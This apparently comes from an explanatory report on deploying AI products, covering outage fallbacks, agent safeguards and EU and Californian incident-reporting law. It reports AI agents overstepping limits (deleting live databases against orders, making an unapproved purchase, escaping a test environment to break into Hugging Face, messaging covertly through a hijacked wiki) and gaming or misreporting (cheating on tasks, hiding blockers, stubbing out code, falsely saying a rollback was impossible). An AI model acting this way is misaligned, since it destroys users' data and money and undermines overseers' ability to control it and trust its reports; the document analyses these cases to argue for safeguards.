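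Faults in shared services can also produce misleading errors. On 2 June, a configuration change overloaded shared infrastructure, including a component that Codex used to enforce request limits. OpenAI (2026) says Codex then rejected requests as if customers had exceeded their limits. A deployer that believed the error message might have bought a larger allowance, which wouldn't have helped.

A network problem caused the longest of these outages. On 23 July, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. OpenAI (2026) began shifting traffic away after 65 minutes. Later, the provider's automatic defences against hostile traffic also blocked legitimate requests in other regions, so moving traffic out of one region didn't fully solve the problem. Some users had problems over a period of six hours and 42 minutes.

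OpenAI doesn't blame the model in any of these seven accounts. Its status page also lists Chat Completions, one of the API's main ways to get an answer from a model, at 99.995% availability, or about two minutes of downtime a month, compared with about 30 minutes for ChatGPT's login. But The Next Web counted roughly 166 incidents on the page in about nine months, so seven detailed accounts are too few to establish how often the model's own servers are at fault.

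The five July outages lasted 616 minutes in total, while a 99.9% availability target allows 44.6 minutes of downtime in a 31-day month. The 616 minutes include every minute in which some users had trouble, so availability measured by requests was presumably much better. OpenAI's accounts of the 2026 outages don't include the share of requests that failed, so outsiders can't calculate how much better.

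### What a second provider adds

A deployer can decide what happens to its own users while it waits for its provider to repair a database. During the 23 July outage, the University of Colorado told people in its *Service Restored* (2026) notice to wait a few minutes and try again. That is good advice for a brief fault, but it doesn't help someone with a deadline much when the problem lasts most of a working day.

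A second provider would have helped during the ChatGPT outage on 20 April, when most rival services remained stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. It might not have helped on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described this overlap as unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to affected "compute partners". No common cause has been publicly confirmed.

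Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 216 minutes in a 30-day month. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for only about one minute a month (0.005 × 0.005 × 43,200). If a tenth of each provider's downtime overlaps with the other's, both are down at once for almost 22 minutes. The second provider still removes 90% of the downtime, but assuming independence underestimates what remains by a factor of 20.

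Before paying for a second provider, a deployer should ask which cloud companies, data centres and networks each provider uses, because both may offer the same model on the same servers. Even providers with separate equipment can fail together if one has an outage and its customers switch to the other and overload it.

### Why a fallback needs its own tests

Switching to another model keeps the service up but changes the system people are using. The new model may interpret the same system prompt differently, refuse different requests, or write an order number in a format the harness can't parse. If the switch happens mid-conversation, the new model may also fail to keep promises the previous one made.

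Suppose the retailer from the earlier example normally gets 92% of answers right with ParcelReply, but only 80% with its fallback. During an outage, customers get two and a half times as many wrong answers while the availability figure stays at 100%. Since the fallback gets 80 of every 100 requests right and 20 wrong, using it is better than closing the assistant only if a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of delivery questions. If the fallback gets only 60% of refund requests right, the limit falls to one and a half times, and the retailer should probably hold those requests for staff.

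The retailer needs to test the fallback on the same evaluation set as the main model, using a prompt written for the fallback and scoring each type of request separately. It also has to rehearse the switch under full load, because the second provider's request limit may be ample for testing but far too low to serve all the retailer's customers. The retailer could keep checking that the fallback works by sending it 1% of everyday traffic, which at these rates would add only about 0.12 percentage points to the overall share of wrong answers.

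A smaller model on the retailer's own computers can keep working when every outside provider is down. It needs machines, maintenance and the same tests. It may also be much less reliable, as the smaller Qwen model was on the business tasks described earlier. The retailer could limit it to simple jobs, such as giving opening hours or sorting messages for staff.

Work that can wait may not need another model, because a *queue* can store requests until the service returns. If 300 emails arrive each hour, an outage as long as the one on 20 April leaves 510 waiting. A system that can answer 400 an hour clears only 100 of the backlog each hour while new emails keep arriving, so it needs about five hours to catch up. It should release the queue gradually to avoid another overload, and skip questions that no longer matter, such as where a parcel is once it has arrived.

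The value of avoiding an outage limits how much a deployer should spend on preventing it. Google gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue. If every request is worth the same, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in $900. That would hardly pay for maintaining and testing a second model, though a pharmacy or an emergency line would have other reasons to keep one.

For many small deployers, the sensible fallback is a manual procedure that specifies which staff take over, which requests they handle first and what they tell everyone else. Staff also need to practise the procedure and be able to open the refund policy and customer contacts without the AI provider's login.

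## What more is needed when the product can act on its own?

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent may have already deleted a file or made a payment by the time anyone reviews its mistake. Rolling back the model reverses neither action, so the team has to decide before deployment what the agent is allowed to do and how to undo each kind of action.

### Replit's deleted database

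Replit's service lets people without programming skills build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports, and then the agent deleted his live database.

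Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had assumed that his test and live versions used separate databases, but they shared one.

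Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked and broken explicit instructions. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was wrong, and Lemkin had his data back by 19 July. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation.

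The agent's explanation for its mistake is no more trustworthy than its advice about recovery. When a language model has to explain an action, it writes a plausible explanation that may not match the real cause. A shared database is also a more useful finding than "panicked" because engineers can fix it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025). He promised separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. On 1 August, Palmer (2025) announced that the agent could now read Replit's documentation and that a new display made the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit (2025) released the planning mode on 5 September.

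According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the live database directly and reads only a copy of it. But if the agent deletes a column or table in the test database, publishing the app applies that change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer try them on a copy, and waits for approval. This is a sound design, but it relies on customers without programming skills understanding the warning. SaaStr also objects that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze, because the agent can still change code in its normal mode.

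### A dozen eggs for $31.43

When OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses websites through a browser, it said the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order, according to Futurism. In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and his logins for grocery services, and a carton of eggs arrived. The purchase cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

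OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements. This suggests that confirmation depended on the model detecting when it was needed. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes another safeguard, in which the agent returns control to the user when it gets stuck, but this wouldn't prevent a wrong purchase that the agent can complete without getting stuck.

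Enforcing confirmation in the harness would be more dependable, but this is difficult in a browser because the software can't easily distinguish the click that places an order from any other click. A limit on the payment card avoids this problem. A $20 limit would have blocked the egg purchase even if nothing had recognised the order button.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It searched for another and found a token (a string of characters that programs use like a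 password) in an unrelated file. It used that token to tell Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface for programs didn't require confirmation.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where its employee Abdelwahab says tokens limited to a single project existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

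The deletion appeared to erase the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars they had booked, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

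Railway was able to restore the data, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both companies confirmed the restoration. Railway says it also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. If it had rehearsed a recovery like this one, it might have told Crane on the first day whether the data could be recovered, and his customers might have waited for it instead of reconstructing it.

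Railway's website already let people reverse a deletion for 48 hours, and Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) extended this to deletions by programs. The company now also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the same thing can't happen again, which is fair for the deletion of a whole volume. But the delay would not help if an agent logged in to the database and erased its rows one by one.

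### Why a missing permission is stronger than a written rule

Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents written rules against this kind of action. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". An instruction is part of the text a model processes. It makes some actions less likely, but the model can still misread it, lose track of it in a long conversation, or treat the current case as an exception. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

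A permission works differently from a rule given to the model because a separate program checks every request. If the token doesn't allow deletions, the program rejects the request, whatever the model writes or concludes. Suppose a model obeys a rule against deletions on 99.9% of the occasions when it would otherwise delete something. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance of at least one forbidden deletion is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the token doesn't allow deletions, the chance is zero unless the checking program has a fault or the agent finds another way in.

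Both exceptions have occurred. The PocketOS agent found another way in when it picked up a token that worked outside the test environment. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

Written rules are still necessary for matters of judgement. A permission system can cap a refund at $50, but it can't determine whether a customer's story justifies one.

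### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | An experiment changes live data, as at Replit | A credential that works in both, as at PocketOS |
| Least permission (only the access a task needs) | The agent uses access that has nothing to do with its task | Misuse of access that the task does need |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | A wrong deletion or payment goes through before anyone sees it | People who approve without reading |
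| Spending limits | Unwanted purchases and runaway costs | Wrong purchases below the limit |
| Tested backups | Deleted or corrupted data | Changes since the last backup, and anything outside it |
| Action logs | Nobody can establish what the agent did | They record harm but don't prevent it |
| A stop that works mid-task | A long series of harmful actions continues | A single fast action |

A confirmation should show the exact action, including details such as the database's name and whether it is live, and the agent must not be able to approve it. Crane suggests a text message or having someone type the volume's name. The message is safer because an agent can type a name too. The product should ask for confirmation only for the few steps that nobody can undo, because a person who receives 200 requests a day will soon approve them by reflex.

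Spending limits should also apply to the cost of running the agent itself. Three and a half days into his project, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. He wrote that he wasn't angry about the charges, but they might be a problem for a business with a fixed budget.

Restoring a database may leave much of an agent's work in place. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, points out that after a few steps an agent has changed the wider computing environment as well as the database. An agent that repairs a web application may have copied code and installed software, and an earlier copy of the database may not work with the current code. StateFork and its companion program, Waypoint, save and restore the whole environment, so an agent can try one approach, return to the starting point and try another.

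Neither program can recall an email or a payment, because those have left the computer. For payments, the more common danger is paying twice. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for people who build AI products, gives the example of an agent that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. If the whole task restarts, the customer is charged again. If the harness has recorded that the charge succeeded, it reuses that result and retries only the receipt. But the record can get lost, so the payment service should also recognise repeated requests. The usual method is to give each charge a unique number and have the service ignore a second request with the same number.

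A stop has to work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its credentials, because a typed order is only another instruction, which the agent may not follow. Even an outside stop helps mainly with slow or repeated harm. If an agent is sending 1,000 wrong emails at one every two seconds, a person who takes a minute to notice and stop it spares 970 customers. The harm at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to react. Stopping can also leave a task half finished, such as a booking cancelled but not refunded, so someone has to go through the log and complete or reverse each step.

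For a small company, separate environments, narrow credentials and a backup with a different provider are probably the best place to start, because they work even when nobody is watching.

### What agents leave out of their reports

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models take harmful shortcuts less often than competing models, at least in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats at ordinary tasks when working as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

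*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. For a deployer, this is the PocketOS problem on a smaller scale.

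The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to guide the choice of a model, but the low figure doesn't justify removing safeguards. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on eight of them. A model could also average 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would be a much bigger problem for a company whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which means deployers have to run their own tests to find such weaknesses.

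Agents also leave problems out of their reports. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely to omit obstacles, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's system card calls "blocker deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so written rules do help here, but asking the agent directly may not. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

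A log made up of an agent's own summaries is least reliable for the tasks that ran into trouble, which are the ones a team most needs to know about. Suppose an agent hits a serious obstacle in 50 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in only 30. The other 20 are among the 970 reports that mention no serious obstacle. A manager who checks 50 of those 970 at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 20.

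The tools and servers, rather than the agent, should write the log. It should record the time of each action, the exact command, the credential used, the result and who approved it, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The storage system's record would have shown that the 9,100-megabyte file was deleted, even though the agent filed no report. Software can then compare every summary with the log and flag any that claims a test passed when no test ran. The agent's account can still help engineers decide what to investigate. For instance, the PocketOS agent's remark about guessing pointed to confusion between the test and live environments, which engineers could check against Railway's records.

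### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Agents can also do very large jobs well. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used them to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that one engineer, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, finished the job in 11 days. The job would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result, but the code and its history are public.

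The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why such rewrites usually overrun. While the engineers work, colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and the new one has to catch up, so a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. The old version hardly has time to change during an 11-day rewrite.

Sumner used Bun's existing test suite to check the agents' translation rather than rely on their claim that it worked. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one platform, it made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

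Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the program would free the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner tried the whole procedure on three files before translating all 1,448.

The agents still took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the shortcuts stopped within hours. Early on, the agents also ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, which stopped after a written ban. Written instructions weren't enough to keep tests from overwhelming the machine, so Sumner had the operating system limit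 the tests' memory and processor use. Those limits didn't cover disk space, and the machine ran out of it and crashed several times.

Even this much checking missed 19 known regressions, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a necessary line of code sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the code worked in the debug build but not in the release build.

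None of these mistakes could destroy a customer's bookings. The agents worked on a separate copy of the code, with every earlier state saved, and the last Zig version remained available. After the new code was merged, volunteers could try it as a canary version before its release, and Claude Code switched to it in June. Lemkin had far less protection. After his database was restored, he found that Replit couldn't guarantee to run even a single test without deleting the database again.

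## What must providers document and report by law?

Companies chose whether to publish most of the postmortems described so far, and what to include in them. Two laws limit that freedom: the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU and Californian rules both target serious harm, which most faults in AI products do not cause.

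### Documents for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which it defines by their purpose. Some carry out sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Others are products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys, or AI components that keep those products safe. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels is not high-risk, even if it is often wrong. Since 2 August 2026, its provider's main duty under the Act has been to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

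Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must prepare *technical documentation* that lets regulators check whether the system complies. It covers the system's purpose and design, its training data, the tests and their results, the known risks, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. The provider must keep it up to date and store it for ten years.

Providers must give deployers a separate document, the *instructions for use*. It must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, when the system may become dangerous, and how staff can supervise it. Much of this would also appear in a good model card, but a provider can't legally omit a section of the instructions just because the results are poor. The system must also record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

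Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend partly on which uses its provider excludes. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that under draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a general ban in the terms of service isn't enough. If the marketing or code examples for a multi-purpose system make a high-risk use foreseeable, the provider has to exclude that use clearly in all its materials. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to screen job applicants may itself become the provider and take on all the provider's duties.

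These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published on 24 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive tasks and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The amendment also lets more mid-sized companies use a simplified form of the technical documentation.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

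- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that one of them is enough. But the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism of this from industry.

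Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries. The first report may be incomplete. Until it has told the authority, the provider may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause, so a team that wants to test repairs on the live system should report first.

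The 15-day reporting period may start before the provider knows about a problem, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose an employer in Spain learns on 3 January 2028 that its hiring tool has been rejecting every applicant over 50, which breaches EU rules against age discrimination. If the period starts when the employer finds out, and the employer takes ten days to tell the provider, the provider has only five days left. Providers therefore have good reason to specify in their contracts how quickly customers must report a problem.

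The European Union's July amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), affects Article 73 indirectly. Its new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter and its text is unchanged, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But its reporting duty covers no systems until the definition of a high-risk system applies. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports too. That is probably right, though the amendment isn't explicit on this point.

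The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a hiring tool launched in November 2027 and never redesigned might therefore never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the *AI Office*, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model, while a start-up that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision of the Act. Article 73 isn't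 on the Act's main list of duties that carry fines, so penalties for failing to report to a national authority largely depend on national law.

The EU's guidance on reporting serious incidents is still unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft that month.

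### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude come under separate rules, which the amendment did not postpone. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. They must also publish a summary of each model's training data and explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it.

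The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of such a model to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

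The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns "without undue delay" into fixed limits. They mostly match those of Article 73:

| Result of the incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
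| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report, companies that have signed the Code must send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so.

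Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and may have to revise their safety framework in response, but they don't have to report them. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to reassure companies that can't tell whether an event qualifies.

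OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, filed a report in such a case. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Hennis finds it hard to fit this into the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure stopped working. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had the report but wouldn't say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The episode took place in the spring, and without the arrival date outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay".

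The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a *transparency report*. The report lists the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, the languages and types of output it supports, and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies can publish this information in a system card or model card. A company can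 therefore comply without publishing how often its model completes a task correctly.

The law's definition of a *critical safety incident* is much narrower than the EU's definition of a serious one. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
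- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A *catastrophic risk* is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

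Outsiders will learn little from these reports. California's public records law doesn't apply to them, so the public can't request them. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Because few companies train models this large, the Office may have to keep even the totals vague to avoid identifying anyone.

### New York and the federal government

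Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Under that agreement, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The agreed starting date is 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish yearly reports.

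A federal law could override both states' laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed clause in a defence bill that would have done so (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the bill without the clause. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In August 2026, OpenAI was still asking California to strengthen SB 53, which suggests no federal law had displaced it by then.

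### Four product failures under the definitions

The table applies the current definitions to four failures described earlier, including some that happened before the duties began. It applies Article 73 as if the high-risk rules were already in effect.

| Failure | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update | No: a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system | Only if OpenAI had reason to link the update to a death or serious harm to someone's health | No |
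| Claude Code's regressions | No: a coding tool isn't a high-risk system | No: worse code isn't serious harm in itself | No |
| OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 | No, for the same reason as the GPT-4o update | Probably not: service returned the same day | No |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, for the same reason as Claude Code | Probably not: lost data might count as harm to property, but Railway restored it | No |

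The GPT-4o update comes closest to a reportable incident, because the Code covers mental as well as physical health and some people had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. But a provider has to report only if it has grounds to suspect a causal link, so the duty does little unless the provider looks for incidents. OpenAI wasn't yet looking for signs of distress in conversations.

The definitions also exclude small harms to many people. If a regression wastes an hour for each of 100,000 programmers, they lose nearly 60 working years in total (at 1,700 hours a year), but nobody has suffered serious harm, so no rule requires a report. New York City's chatbot would probably also fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, because it gave out information and didn't decide who received a public service.

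Other laws can require companies to report the same failures. If PocketOS had held Europeans' booking records, the accidental loss of that data could have been a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company must notify a regulator of such a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. EU banks must report major IT failures to their supervisors, whether or not the software contains AI. A deployer that checks only the AI rules could easily miss a shorter deadline under these other laws.

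### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also told the EU's AI Office (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One weakness is that the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. A company could therefore argue that a breach without serious harm doesn't qualify.

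California did not require a report because, the state said, the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53's definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI could still have filed a report voluntarily, but the public would have no way of knowing because the reports are confidential.

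Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047, in favour of this narrower one. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report any incident that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. It would probably have covered the break-in. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

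Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore had to rely on other powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI and, on 16 November, sued it under California's Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the complaint. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

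OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it return money, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaches of its own rules, such as failing to report an incident that meets the threshold.

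The suit shows that a state can act against an AI company without a specific reporting duty, but suing is a slow way to get information. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI's announcement and said he still lacked a full list of incidents. The Commission has an advantage because it can demand information under the AI Act. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

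### Too narrow, or too much of a burden?

Critics have a good case that the duties are narrow and late. SB 53 missed the kind of event that its author most wanted to catch, and Article 73 won't have practical effect before December 2027. In most cases, both laws also require reports only after harm occurs, although a near miss can reveal the same fault before anyone gets hurt. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that says the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build its capacity to verify those declarations.

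Companies object to the cost and the uncertainty. The EU partly accepted this argument when it postponed the high-risk duties, acknowledging in the amendment that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. Vague terms such as "serious harm to property" may also lead to *defensive reporting*, in which companies report every doubtful case to protect themselves. If this produced 10,000 reports a year, reading them would take about six full-time staff at an hour per report, or about 50 at a day per report, which is more than the whole 36-person unit at the AI Office. The important reports would also be harder to find.

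Regulators can address both complaints because they partly call for different remedies. They could keep the short deadlines for severe harm and ask companies for a brief standard form, perhaps every three months, covering near misses and faults that affect many users. Companies that have signed the Code already have to consider near misses, so compiling them should add fairly little work. For a fault like Claude Code's, the form might need only the dates, the product, the share of users affected and the repair.

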